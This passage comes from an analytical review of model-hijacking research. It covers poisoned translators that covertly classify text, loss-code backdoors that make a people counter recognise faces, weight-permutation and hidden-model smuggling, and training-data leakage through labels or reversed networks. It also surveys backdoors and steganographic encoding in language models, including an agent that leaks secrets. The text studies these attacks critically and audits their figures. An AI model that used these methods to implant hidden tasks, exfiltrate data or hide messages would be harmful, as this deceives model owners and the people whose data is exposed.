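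| Language modelling | SST-2 | 67.48% | 50% | 94.38% | 39% |

The translator's output preserves news topics almost completely. Topics may be easier to learn than sentiment, but a 38-word news item also has more room for marker words than a nine-word review.

Hijacking barely changed how well the models did their original tasks. BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, on a scale up to 100. The clean translator scored 28.47, and the hijacked ones scored between 28.16 and 29.01. The summariser's scores, which measure a similar overlap, changed by about a tenth of a point. An owner who tested either model on ordinary data would find nothing wrong.

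GPT-2 was the exception on both counts. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 12.66 to 14.05, and it classified only about two-thirds of the reviews correctly, when random guessing would get half. Si and colleagues attribute this to the freedom of the task. A continuation doesn't have to follow a source as a translation does, so the model is less likely to produce the marker words. The training examples can't have helped. One of them continues a film review with "our Supreme Court did have this because in what". That sentence would look odd in any text, but Si and colleagues don't score the disguise for GPT-2 because they consider almost any output from such a model acceptable.

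They also hid the film reviews in a classifier that sorts news by topic. Because a classifier already has labels to reuse, they left the texts unaltered and matched the review labels to the news labels in order. The classifier scored 91.28% on reviews and 94.54% on news, within about a point of clean models. Anyone who reads the training data will find film reviews labelled with news topics, just as anyone who looks through the photographs will find undisguised digits.

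### The price in readable text

The disguise is much weaker than the BLEU scores for ordinary text suggest. In the main setting for film reviews, the program altered 54.74% of the words in the translations. One reviewer asks whether the worse half of the film *Dragonfly* is the part where nothing happens or the part where something does. In the German translation, the program changed "is" to "becomes" and "or" to "but", and put one article in the wrong case. In an English summary of a film, it changed "his future wife, who becomes his slave" to "his then wife, whom becomes an slave".

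Si and colleagues acknowledge the errors but argue that a few more will not alarm anyone, because text from the internet is already full of typing and grammar mistakes. This is plausible for a training set of millions of sentences that nobody reads. It is less convincing for the hijacked translator itself, because Ditto needs no special mark in the input, so any customer who asks for a German version of a film review will probably get the odd wording too. ONION, a filter that looks for words that make a sentence less fluent, flagged most of the doctored translations, but at every setting it also flagged more than half of the ordinary ones.

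The number of rounds determines how much the program alters the text. Si and colleagues trained translation models on film reviews doctored for one to ten rounds. They used BLEU to measure how well the attack was disguised, this time by comparing the hijacked model's translations of new reviews with Google's.

| Rounds | Words altered | Success rate | BLEU on reviews | BLEU on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
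| 1 | 25.31% | 52.98% | 41.88 | 28.28 |
| 3 | 49.17% | 74.20% | 35.83 | 28.25 |
| 5 | 54.74% | 84.63% | 28.34 | 28.16 |
| 7 | 55.73% | 88.88% | 21.68 | 28.13 |
| 10 | 55.12% | 88.76% | 14.88 | 28.31 |

More rounds make the hidden answer easier to read and the translation worse. The attacker gains nothing after seven rounds, which Si and colleagues explain by saying that the sentences hardly change after that point. But the translation quality fell by another 6.8 points between seven and ten rounds, so the program more likely kept replacing words it had already replaced, which would leave the share of altered words the same.

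The table also casts doubt on their main evidence for the disguise. A clean translator scored 28.41 on the reviews and the hijacked one scored 28.34 after five rounds, but the match is a coincidence. The poisoned examples started out as Google translations of film reviews, so training on them teaches the model to translate such text the way Google does, and Google's translations are also the reference for scoring. After one round the hijacked model scored 41.88, far above the clean one. By the fifth round the doctoring had lowered its score by 13.5 points, which cancelled the gain from imitating Google. The same gain helps to explain why hijacking raised the score on AG News from 18.40 to 34.66. Si and colleagues attribute that rise to extra practice on long news texts with unfamiliar words, which is part of the same explanation.

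An attacker can also change the words assigned to each label or choose a larger victim model. Smaller word sets worked about as well, with a success rate of 87.16% for 50 words per label and 85.89% for ten. A single word per label failed, at 49.54%, because the most common stopwords already appear in most normal translations. Common nouns and verbs did slightly worse than stopwords, at 77.64% and 82.68%. The biggest gain came from attacking the large version of BART, which raised the success rate to 92.20% while BLEU on reviews fell only from 28.34 to 26.73. If that pattern continued, today's much larger models would be easier to hijack, but Si and colleagues didn't test any.

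### How much poison a generator needs

The attacker's share of the translation data is about 1.4%, not 0.0139% as the paper reports. The attacker added 63,450 doctored examples to 4,548,885 ordinary ones, a ratio of 0.0139, which the paper prints as a percentage without multiplying by 100. All the poisoning rates in the same table are too low by this factor of 100.

Even 1.4% is small compared with the 17% to 44% in the 2022 experiments with an object classifier, mainly because the translation set is so large. The summariser had far less ordinary data, so the same film reviews made up 18% of the total. That share was 13 times as large as the translator's, but the success rate was only five points higher. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share.

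The attack needs many poisoned examples. With half of the 63,450 examples, the success rate on the translator fell to 75.80%, and with a quarter it was 61.35%. With 6,345 examples it was 52.87%, barely better than guessing. Going from half the examples to the full set added almost nine points, so even more examples might have helped further. For simple backdoors, *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) cites research in which the amount of poisoned data needed stays the same regardless of the size of the model and its clean training data. If hidden tasks behave similarly, an attacker would need at least tens of thousands of examples, but that number would not grow with the victim's dataset.

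### Several hidden tasks in one model

One translator can hold more than one hidden task. Si and colleagues poisoned a translator with film reviews, tweets and news items together, and it scored 84.98% on the reviews, 57.03% on the tweets and 92.91% on the news. Compared with the single-task results, the tweet score rose by 1.7 points and neither of the other scores fell by more than 0.4 points. Si and colleagues say they poisoned less than 1% of the training data, but the three sets contain 229,065 examples, which is 4.8% of it. They also say the translator's utility was unharmed, but they give no BLEU score for the three-task model.

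The attacker never specifies which hidden task the model should perform, and two further experiments show what determines it. In the first, two attackers used the same word sets with opposite meanings, so that words standing for "positive" in short SST-2 reviews stood for "negative" in long IMDB reviews. Both tasks still worked, with success rates of 88.65% and 77.84%, compared with 89.68% and 80.47% when the meanings agreed. In the second, both attackers used SST-2, and the success rate dropped to 49.30%. The meaning the model assigns to the words evidently depends on the kind of text, and contradictory examples cancel out when both tasks use the same kind.

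This limits what the attacker can ask for. A translator with all three tasks will give the topic of a news item and the mood of a tweet, but the attacker cannot request the mood of a news item. Two hidden tasks on the same kind of text would need either separate sets of marker words in the same sentence or a signal in the input to show which task to run.

Such signals are common in research on large language models. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes models trained with eight implanted behaviours, each activated by its own sequence of three random words. Two switch the output to French or German, two steer the text towards a positive or negative situation, two force upper or lower case, and two make the model write that its name is Bob or Alice. The experiment shows that several implants fit in one model, but they are simpler than the tasks in Ditto because none of them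 makes the model sort its inputs into classes and report the result in code. The two names are fixed strings, and the other implants change the style of an answer the model would give anyway.

### The gap in work on large language models

Few researchers have tried to hide a whole task in a large language model. In August 2024, He and colleagues counted only two existing hijacking methods, the 2022 attack and Ditto. The most recent hijacking paper, by Shi and colleagues, is again about images. No direct successor to Ditto seems to have appeared for the models of 2025 and 2026.

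The word "hijacking" is common in this literature, but its meaning has shifted. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes an ordinary backdoor that survives when someone merges several language models into one. In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung attack a model through the text in its prompt, without changing its training.

Some attacks come closer to model hijacking. *Lethe* (2025) describes virtual prompt injection, in which poisoned training data make a model respond to requests on a certain topic as if the user had added a secret instruction. If that instruction set out a complete task, the result would resemble Ditto. *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) plants a trigger that makes a single-purpose assistant, such as a mathematics tutor, accept any other request. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) puts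 the technique of dividing up the vocabulary to a new use by training language models to encode secrets from their prompts.

The gap probably exists because a general-purpose chatbot will say whether a film review is positive if someone asks, so nobody needs 63,450 poisoned examples to make it do that. Ditto makes sense against models that do one job and ignore instructions, as the translators and summarisers of 2023 did. It would still make sense for a task that a chatbot's owner has blocked, but no one seems to have tested that.

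Ditto's code is also crude by current standards, since it rewrites half a sentence to convey one of two answers. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) describes a way to hide an entire message in fluent text no longer than the message, though the sender has to control how the model picks each word. A poisoned model would have to learn its code from examples, which is harder, but a code that mangles grammar less than Ditto's is clearly possible.

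### Hiding a text task in an image classifier

Ditto hides one kind of text task in another. *Vera Verto* (Zhang, Salem and colleagues, 2024) makes an image classifier sort sentences. The attacker turns each sentence into a picture that looks like the model owner's photographs, submits it to the classifier and translates the resulting label back into a label for the sentence. For example, a restaurant review might become a picture of a horse, which the classifier labels "airplane", and the attacker reads that label as one star.

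The program that makes the pictures, the Blender, extends the Camouflager from the 2022 attack. It first passes the sentence x_h through BERT, which turns each word into a list of numbers. A small network called the adapter, A, reshapes these numbers into a form that an image encoder can process. From there the design is familiar, with two encoders and a decoder D that merge the sentence with an ordinary picture x_o:

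x_c = D[E_h(A(BERT(x_h))), E_o(x_o)]

Training again minimises the sum of a visual loss and a semantic loss, this time with squared differences:

‖x_c − x_o‖² + ‖ℓ(A(BERT(x_h))) − φ(x_c)‖²

The semantic loss now compares features of a sentence with features of a picture. These come from different networks and have different sizes, so an extra layer ℓ converts the sentence's features to the size of the picture's. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the adapter's output directly, without the decoder. The resulting images look like random noise, and they lowered the accuracy of one object classifier to 46% with one hidden task and 33% with the other.

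The hidden tasks were to predict the star rating of Yelp reviews, from one to five, and to sort articles from Sogou, a Chinese news collection, into five topics. Random guessing scores 20% on either task if the classes are equally common. The attacker added 5,000 pictures to each training set. The third original task used STL-10, a smaller collection of object photographs similar to CIFAR-10.

| Original task | Attacker's share of the data | News topics | Star ratings |
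|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 7.7% | 94% | 65% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 9.1% | 94% | 68% |
| Objects (STL-10) | 50% | 95% | 65% |

The 95% figure is for MNIST in the abstract but for STL-10 in the results section. Text classifiers trained on the full datasets were only one point better on news topics and one to four points better on star ratings. The image classifiers lost less than two points on their original tasks.

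These results are impressive for 5,000 examples, given that Ditto got almost nothing from 6,345. But the attacker's own software does most of the classifying. Before building the Blender, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune BERT on the hidden task, which makes it a working classifier of reviews. They then discard its last layer, which outputs the answer, and encode the output of the remaining layers in a picture. The victim's network only has to read the answer from that picture. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the success rate dropped sharply, and adding more poisoned pictures did not make up for it.

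They expected the attack to need spare capacity in the victim's network, so they tried a simple network that scored only 53% on its original task. The hidden task worked well there too, which surprised them but is easier to explain if the sentences arrive already sorted. Sorting doesn't explain as easily why a Blender trained on restaurant reviews lost at most two points when they used it for news, and vice versa. They don't say whether they fine-tuned BERT for the new task first.

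*Vera Verto* therefore makes little sense as parasitic computing, because anyone who can run the Blender could put the last layer back on BERT and sort the reviews without a victim's model. The attack still threatens the owner's reputation, because the hijacked classifier does return the answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a few successful queries could serve as evidence against the owner.

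Zhang and colleagues address one weakness of the 2022 attack, which is that its labels contradict the pictures. They suggest finding photographs that a classifier mislabels with high confidence, then picking by hand those that even people would struggle to name, since a wrong label on a confusing picture raises less suspicion. They show examples but don't report how well the attack works with them. In the main experiments they used 100 random photographs for 5,000 sentences, so each photograph appears 50 times on average, under up to five labels. These near-copies would make up half of the STL-10 training set.

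Nobody has yet hidden an image task in a text model. Zhang and colleagues expect this to be much harder than hiding a text task in an image model, because an attacker can blend a sentence into the pixels of a photograph but can't hide a photograph in a sentence without changing its words. Si and colleagues left their inputs unmodified for the same reason.

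## Attackers who control the training code or the weights

An attacker who can only add examples to a training set needs thousands of them and usually has to disguise them. But model owners also install open-source training code, pay an outside service to train for them, or download a finished model. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) considers a marketplace in which companies run a stranger's training program on their own data. The stranger doesn't observe the training run, but the program can still produce a model that is "in effect, trained on two tasks".

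### One loss for two tasks

Such a program minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α_o L_o + α_h L_h

L_o is the usual loss on the original task, L_h is the loss on the hidden task, and the weights α_o and α_h add up to one. Data poisoning produces the same weighted sum indirectly. When 40,000 of 90,000 training images come from the attacker, the average loss over the training set is 0.56 times the average for the owner's images plus 0.44 times the average for the attacker's. A poisoner can raise the weight on the attacker's images only by adding more of them, but someone who controls the code can set it directly.

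Control of the code or the weights also lets the attacker choose how the hidden task uses the network:

L = α_o L(f(x; Θ), z) + α_h L(g(x′; Θ), y)

Here f is the owner's network with weights Θ, x and z are an input and a label of the original task, and x′ and y are an input and an answer of the hidden task. The new term g can be any second computation that uses the same weights. It might be the owner's network itself, that network with its weights in a different order, a different network built from the same weights, or the owner's network with an extra layer at the end.

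Both losses can be low at once because large networks have spare capacity. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the original task requires only that 2a + b = 4. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, so the attacker can add a requirement, such as a − b = −1, and training will settle on a = 1 and b = 2, which meets both requirements exactly. With only two weights, adding a third requirement would usually make it impossible to meet all three. The image network ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, and CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 training images, so many settings of the weights do the original task about equally well. Training with the hidden loss finds one that also does the attacker's task.

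Spare capacity doesn't help if the two tasks require different labels for the same input. The attacker then needs a trigger to separate the two tasks' inputs. Ordinary multi-task networks avoid the conflict by giving each task its own output layer, but *Transpose Attack* (2023) points out that extra output layers may look suspicious when someone exports the model.

### Blind Backdoors: a people counter that recognises faces

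*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack that changes only the code that computes the loss. For each batch of training examples, the malicious code makes copies with a trigger, works out the hidden-task label for each copy, and returns a weighted sum of the normal and hidden-task losses instead of the normal loss alone. The copies exist only in memory during training, so an owner who inspects the training folder won't find them. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model.

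A blind attacker can't find good values for α_o and α_h by trial and error, so the code calculates them during training. It computes the gradient of each loss, a list of numbers that describes how the loss changes with each weight, and chooses the values that minimise

‖α_o ∇L_o + α_h ∇L_h‖²

where neither value is negative and they add up to one. For example, suppose the two gradients are at right angles and the hidden task's is twice as long. The formula then gives α_o = 0.8 and α_h = 0.2, and a small step reduces both losses at the same rate. With equal weights, the hidden loss would fall four times as fast as the original one.

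Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared calculated weights with three equal weights on a network that reads two-digit handwritten numbers. A small pattern of pixels in the corner makes the network add the digits, and another makes it multiply them, so 73 becomes 10 or 21. With calculated weights, the network read 96.0% of ordinary numbers correctly and scored 95.2% on sums and 95.5% on products. With equal weights, it scored 94.5%, 93.1% and 94.0%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say their method improved accuracy on the original task by at least 3%, but the gain here is only 1.6 points.

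Unlike in Ditto, the attacker can therefore choose between hidden tasks on the same input by choosing the trigger.

The best-known hidden task in the paper is covert face recognition. The network's original task is to count the people in a photograph, using the labels "1", "2", "3", "4" and "5 or more". When one particular pixel is off, the five labels instead indicate which of four chosen people is in the picture, or that none of them is. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a ResNet-18 on 22,424 photographs. The backdoor lowered its counting accuracy from 87.3% to 86.9%. The backdoored network identified the four people with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for a clean network.

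The 62% probably covers only photographs that show one of the four targets. The targets appear in fewer than 2% of the training pictures, so a network that always answered "none of them" would score 98% on the whole collection. The paper doesn't report how often the network mistakes a stranger for a target, which matters a great deal when targets are rare. If 18 photographs in 1,000 showed a target, the network would recognise about 11 of them. If it also mistook 5% of the other photographs for targets, it would raise about 49 false alarms, and more than four in five of its identifications would be wrong.

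The attack also faces two practical obstacles. First, the malicious code has to label the training photographs for the hidden task, so it needs either names in their metadata or its own face classifier. The four people in the experiment each had over 90 pictures in the collection. Second, someone has to switch off the pixel. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the attacker could read the answers from public attendance counts or dashboards without access to the model, but an attacker who can alter a camera's pictures can probably also look at them. The attack makes more sense if the counting service accepts uploads, because the attacker can then change the pixel in their own photographs and get the answer from the service.

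The attack could reach many victims through a popular code library. For this reason, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the field, considers code poisoning the type of backdoor attack with the widest range of victims. Anyone who reads the source code carefully can find the attack, but the automated tests in the three most popular libraries of the time checked only the shape of the loss, not its value.

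*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack that hides deeper in the software, in an extension to the runtime, the program that carries out the calculations for training. When the extension detects an invisible mark in a poisoned image, it amplifies that image's effect on the weights. A single poisoned image was enough for a standard backdoor to succeed more than 97% of the time. That backdoor gives one fixed answer, so the result doesn't show that a single image could teach a network a whole hidden task.

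### TrojanNet: the same weights in a different order

The other three attacks need someone who trains the model, such as a dishonest employee or contractor. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) presents *TrojanNet*, a way to smuggle a secret network out of a company inside a public one. The employee trains the public network, the company publishes it, and an accomplice downloads the file and rearranges the weights within each layer to get a network that does the secret task.

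A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. With weights 3, −1 and 2 and inputs 1, 1 and 0, it gives 3 − 1 = 2. With the weights reordered to −1, 2 and 3, the same inputs give −1 + 2 = 1. The two versions of the neuron contain the same weights but respond to different patterns. To find weights that work in both orders, the attacker trains the network to minimize the sum of the public version's loss and the rearranged version's loss.

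A random-number generator produces the rearrangement from a short key, which can be a memorable password, so the accomplice doesn't need a list of millions of positions. Without a key, the weights stay in their normal order and the network performs only its public task.

Guo and colleagues tested pairs of tasks on ResNet-50 and found that hiding a second network lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any of the four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.5% for a network trained only on that task and between 94.0% and 94.4% for one that shared its weights with a second task. These figures are averages over five training runs, which makes them more reliable than most in the hijacking literature. Because training treats both tasks alike, Guo and colleagues use the same figures whichever task is public. They acknowledge that the secret task can't have more classes than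 the public network has outputs, so a network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 couldn't hide one for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100.

They also tested how much spare capacity a network has by training one ResNet-50 with ten keys, so that ten different arrangements of its weights all had to recognise objects. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet-18 lost more, as one would expect if the hidden networks use spare capacity.

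Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 normally uses, could reveal the hidden network. It stores averages of the values passing through each layer. Each arrangement of the weights needs its own set of averages, and an inspector who finds two sets will suspect a second network. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with group normalisation, which stores no averages. Adding a second task still lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, but switching to group normalisation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.1% to 68.2% even without a hidden task.

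The secret network is hard to find without the key. Guo and colleagues prove that deciding whether any rearrangement of the weights does a suspected task well is NP-complete, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Finding such a rearrangement wouldn't prove that someone had hidden a network on purpose. They took a harmless network trained on CIFAR-100, rearranged its weights to match those of a CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible, and got 90.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. There are so many possible rearrangements that some will do a task nobody trained the network for.

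### Matryoshka: a secret model inside a published one

*Matryoshka* (2022) also involves an insider and an outside accomplice, but the secret model can be larger than the public one and have a different architecture. The paper reports hiding one secret model 26 times the size of the public model, or eight models for different purposes, "with almost no utility loss". The accomplice downloads the public model and rebuilds the secret one from it, needing only the secret model's architecture and a few secret whole numbers.

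*House of Cans*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, describes a closely related scheme in which a small file can hold a large model. A public model and a secret model both take their weights from one pool of numbers, which training adjusts. Suppose the pool contains five numbers, a to e. A public model with seven weights might start at a and wrap around, which gives a, b, c, d, e, a, b. A secret model with twelve weights might start at c and go round more than twice. The starting points are part of the secret, and the real scheme also shuffles the numbers. In each round of training, a separate update is calculated for each use of a number, and the number is changed by the average of those updates.

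After the company publishes the public model, the accomplice recovers the pool from that model's weights and uses it to fill in the secret model's weights. If the pool is smaller than the public model, the public model contains several copies of the pool, so the accomplice can often restore weights that someone has deleted to shrink the model.

The "26 times" therefore refers to the number of weights in the secret model, not to the amount of information it contains. If *Matryoshka* shares weights in this way, the secret model uses each number in the pool at least 26 times on average. The results suggest that a large network with many repeated weights often works about as well as a normal one.

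Pan and colleagues' main experiments used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 as the public model, which lost less than 1% of its accuracy. Their secret models are mainly meant to memorise private data and reproduce it for the accomplice, whereas those in the 2022 version of *Matryoshka* perform tasks learned from such data.

### CAMH: more hidden classes than labels

CAMH, the attack by He and colleagues, removes the limit on the number of hidden classes by using the scores from which a classifier picks its label. The attacker trains a private layer that converts these scores into one score for each hidden class.

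Suppose the owner's model has two labels, with scores s₁ and s₂, and the hidden task has four classes. The private layer could compute

s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂, −s₁ + s₂, −s₁ − s₂

and choose the largest. Scores of 3 and 1 give 4, 2, −2 and −4, so the answer is the first class. Scores of 3 and −1 give 2, 4, −4 and −2, so the answer is the second. The owner sees the first label both times, but the attacker gets two different answers.

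CAMH also adds a fixed pattern of noise to every hidden-task image, which training adjusts to bring those images closer to what the network expects. Each round of training has three steps. The first improves the network on the original task, the second trains it together with the private layer on the hidden task, and the third adjusts the noise. (The algorithm printed in the appendix updates only the private layer in the second step, but the main text includes the network. The results support the main text, because a network trained only on handwritten digits would be unlikely to read 88% of house numbers, as one did without the layer or the noise.)

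The attacker needs three things for this:

- full control of training, either as a contractor who trains the model for a company or as someone who uploads a finished model to a marketplace;
- the private layer and the noise pattern, which the attacker keeps and never publishes;
- the full list of scores from the model after the owner puts it into service.

Many services might not meet the last condition. If the owner's interface returns only the top label, the private layer doesn't get the scores it needs. If it returns probabilities, the attacker could probably train the layer on their logarithms, which differ from the scores only by a shared constant, but He and colleagues don't test this.

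When the conditions hold, the attack works well. With house numbers as the original task and 43 kinds of traffic sign as the hidden one, the Exploitability Ratio was 85%. A clean network classified 92.7% of the signs correctly, so the hijacked one must have classified about 79% correctly, although it had only ten labels. It also kept 98.6% of the clean model's accuracy on house numbers, a loss of about 1.3 points. The weakest pairs had ratios just above 60%. One of them had handwritten digits as the original task and traffic signs as the hidden one. The larger ResNet-34 raised that pair's ratio by nearly ten points, which again fits the idea of spare capacity.

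Most of the attack's success comes from controlling the training. With handwritten digits as the original task and house numbers as the hidden one, a ResNet-18 reached a ratio of 92.2% without the layer or the noise. Adding both raised the ratio to 94.7%, but adding only the layer lowered it slightly to 92.0%. The layer is needed only when the hidden task has more classes than the original.

CAMH is much less stealthy in use than in training. He and colleagues argue that the hidden-task images need no disguise because they never leave the attacker's hands, but this is true only during training. Once the model is in service, the attacker has to send such images to the owner, and a house number with some noise on it still looks like a house number. An owner who checks the logs of a handwriting service would see thousands of house numbers.

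### Whose computer runs the hidden task

The four attacks all cost the original task little, but only two of them can make the owner's service do the hidden task.

| Attack | Activated by | Cost to the original task | Works through the owner's interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind Backdoors (face recognition) | One pixel in the photograph | 0.4 points | Yes, the label is enough |
| TrojanNet | A key that rearranges the weights | Under 1 point in pairs | No |
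| Matryoshka | Secret numbers and the hidden architecture | "Almost no utility loss" | No |
| CAMH | Noise in the image and a private layer | Up to about 2% of accuracy | Yes, with the full scores |

The difference comes from g, the second computation in the joint loss. In Blind Backdoors, g is the owner's network. In CAMH, it is the owner's network followed by a small layer on the attacker's computer. In both cases, the owner's machine does most of the computation whenever the attacker sends a query. In TrojanNet and Matryoshka, g is a network that the owner's machine never runs, so someone has to obtain the weights, rearrange them and run the resulting network elsewhere.

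As designed, TrojanNet and Matryoshka are ways to smuggle a model out of a company. They don't fit the 2022 definition of model hijacking well, because the deployed model never does the second task and its owner doesn't pay for the computing. TrojanNet could run on the owner's machine if the attacker's software were there to rearrange the weights for each query. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this an exceptionally strong requirement, and an attacker who met it could run a separate network there instead. Some newer attacks through published weights don't need a query from the attacker. The one in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) makes a language-model agent leak secrets when someone first uses it.

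CAMH is the best fit for parasitic computing among the attacks so far. Its private layer needs only 473 numbers to read 43 kinds of traffic sign from ten scores, while the owner's ResNet-18 has over 11 million. Adding a fixed noise pattern also takes almost no computing, whereas the Camouflager and the Blender are whole neural networks. But the CAMH attacker has already trained the whole model and can keep a copy, so using the owner's service only saves them from running it themselves.

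## Hidden tasks that leak data

An attacker can also use a hidden task to leak data. The victims may be the model's owner, whose training data can include medical scans or customers' photographs, or the people who give the finished model their own pictures and documents. The people counter that secretly recognises faces is an attack on the second group.

### Spelling out training data in labels

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, by Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, describes an attack called capacity abuse. In the marketplace described earlier, the attacker's training program runs in a sealed environment and can't send anything out. Once a company puts the finished model into service, the attacker retrieves the leaked data by querying it like any other customer, and needs only the top label from each query.

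The malicious code adds synthetic images to the training set. This looks like data augmentation, the common practice of adding flipped or distorted copies of the training images. Each synthetic image is black except for one pixel, whose brightness comes from a random-number generator whose key the attacker knows. Its label is a piece of the secret. Suppose the classifier has the ten CIFAR-10 labels, numbered from 0 to 9, and the secret begins with 7 and 3. The code labels the first synthetic image "horse" and the second "cat". After training, the attacker uses the key to make the same two images again, submits them to the classifier, and reads 7 and 3 from the labels it returns.

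The label of a synthetic image can't be inferred from the image itself, so the network has to memorise each image-label pair. This hidden task needs to work only on images from the training set, whereas a hijacked digit reader must also work on new digits. Overfitting, which developers normally try to avoid, makes the attack possible.

The number of labels limits how fast the data can leak. One label from a list of c carries at most log₂ c bits, so

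number of queries ≥ bits in the secret / log₂ c

With ten labels, each answer carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. In 16 shades of grey, each pixel takes 4 bits, so the picture takes 4,096 bits. Dividing by log₂ 10 and rounding up shows that the attacker needs at least 1,234 queries. To reach that minimum, the code would have to treat the picture as one binary number with 4,096 digits and convert it to a decimal number with up to 1,234 digits, each stored as one label. A simpler code uses only eight of the ten labels, each standing for three bits, and takes 1,366 queries. Song and colleagues used an even simpler code, with two synthetic images for each pixel, which took 2,048 queries.

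| Original task | Labels | Queries per leaked image | Synthetic images | Images leaked | Accuracy (clean model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 10 | 2,048 | 98,000 | 50 | 91.5% (92.9%) |
| Whose face it is | 530 | 2,500 | 110,000 | 44 | 86.4% (90.1%) |
| Man or woman | 2 | 10,000 | 170,000 | 17 | 96.9% (97.4%) |

(At 2,048 queries each, 98,000 synthetic images would be enough for about 48 photographs, slightly fewer than the 50 in the paper.)

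In theory, the face recogniser's choice among 530 names could carry about nine bits, but Song and colleagues used only four because training did not converge with more. Even with four, this model lost the most accuracy.

The leaked pictures are recognisable. For the objects, the average error was about 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. If the decoder gives each pixel the darkest value its shade covers, rounding to 16 shades would account for 7.5 of that, so the network must have memorised nearly all the labels correctly. The method also works on text. A classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics leaked the first 100 words of 79 posts, with about 99% of the words correct when the attacker knew the vocabulary of the training texts.

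Fifty photographs are a tiny part of a training set of 50,000, but leaking even one medical scan could be a serious breach. The attack is also easy to notice for anyone who looks. In the experiments in the table, there were two or three synthetic images for every real one, which makes training much slower, and the attacker later has to send thousands of almost black pictures to recover each photograph.

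### Running a classifier backwards

An attacker who obtains the model's weights can extract far more. Song and colleagues also hid compressed training data in the last binary digits of each weight, where changes hardly affect the output. A CIFAR-10 classifier held 8.3 million bits this way, enough for about 2,000 of the grey pictures even without compression, and lost only 0.14 points of accuracy. But this method only stores data in the weights and doesn't give the network a second task. Adding very slight random noise to the weights erases the data.

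*Transpose Attack*, by Amit, Levy and Mirsky, makes the network reproduce its training images. It applies to protected environments, such as a platform that lets researchers train models on hospital scans and export the models but not the scans. The attacker trains a model there or tampers with the training software. Anyone who receives the exported weights and knows how to run the network backwards can then recover the images. Querying a deployed copy would not reveal them, because its host only runs the network forwards.

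An attacker can run a layer backwards by transposing its table of weights, which turns the rows into columns. Suppose a layer with three inputs and two outputs stores its six weights in the rows (1, 2), (0, 1) and (3, 0). The inputs 1, 0 and 2 give the outputs 7 and 2. After the table is transposed, the layer takes two numbers and returns three. The input (1, 0) now gives (1, 0, 3), and (0, 1) gives (2, 1, 0). Transposing every layer's table and reversing the order of the layers turns a classifier, which takes thousands of pixel values and returns ten scores, into a generator that takes ten numbers and returns a picture.

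The reversed layer doesn't undo the original one. Feeding 7 and 2 back in gives (11, 2, 21) instead of the original input, (1, 0, 2). The network therefore has to learn the backward task separately. Training alternates between adjusting the weights to classify images and adjusting the same weights to reproduce chosen training images when the network runs in reverse.

The attacker also needs to know which ten numbers produce which picture. Amit and colleagues give image i of class c the address

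I(i, c) = Gray(i) + E(c)

Gray(i) is the image's number in Gray code, a way of counting in which neighbouring numbers differ in only one digit. In ordinary binary, 15 and 16 are 01111 and 10000, which differ in all five digits, but in Gray code they are 01000 and 11000. E(c) moves the images of each class to their own region. Similar images then have similar addresses, which makes it easier for the network to store what they have in common. With 10,000 handwritten digits, this scheme lowered the error to 0.014, compared with 0.026 for ordinary counting without the class term. It also lets the attacker go through the collection in order or request a specific image, such as the 472nd car.

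A small network reproduced all 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. A larger one, trained on celebrity portraits, reproduced 21,200 of them, showing 800 people, in good quality. Photographs of objects have less in common with one another, but the networks could still store at least 5,000 of them in recognisable form, a hundred times as many as the label attack leaked.

Storing more photographs in a model lowers the quality of each one. Amit and colleagues tested this by training new classifiers on the stolen photographs. With 2,048 photographs, a classifier reached 63.9% accuracy, close to the 66.4% reached by one trained on the originals. With 4,096, the stolen set gave 61.2%, against 78.5% for the originals. A thief who wants a usable training set would therefore do best to take about 2,000 photographs per model, and would have to export 25 models to get all of CIFAR-10. A thief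 who wants to expose private photographs can accept lower quality and take more from each model.

The images were still recognisable at a noise level 100,000 times as high as the one that erased data hidden in the last digits of the weights. A better test for this attack is to run the network backwards and search for an input that produces something close to the average training image. For a network trained on objects, the remaining error was 0.226 without the hidden task and 0.002 with it. The test separated clean from infected models perfectly for four of the five networks and almost perfectly for the fifth. But it checks only for memorised images, so it could miss a different task hidden in the backward direction.

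### Private facts in a confidence score

A company that trains a classifier can also use it to spy on the people who run it. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) consider users who run the classifier on their own phones, can inspect all its weights, and send the company only the resulting scores, not their photographs. The company can get the leaked data from those scores alone. This isn't hijacking by the 2022 definition, because the attacker owns the model, but the model still performs a second task that its users don't know about.

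Suppose a smile detector returns a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means "smiling". Let y be 1 for a smile and s be 1 if the person is white, and let the detector compute

score = 0.8y + 0.2s

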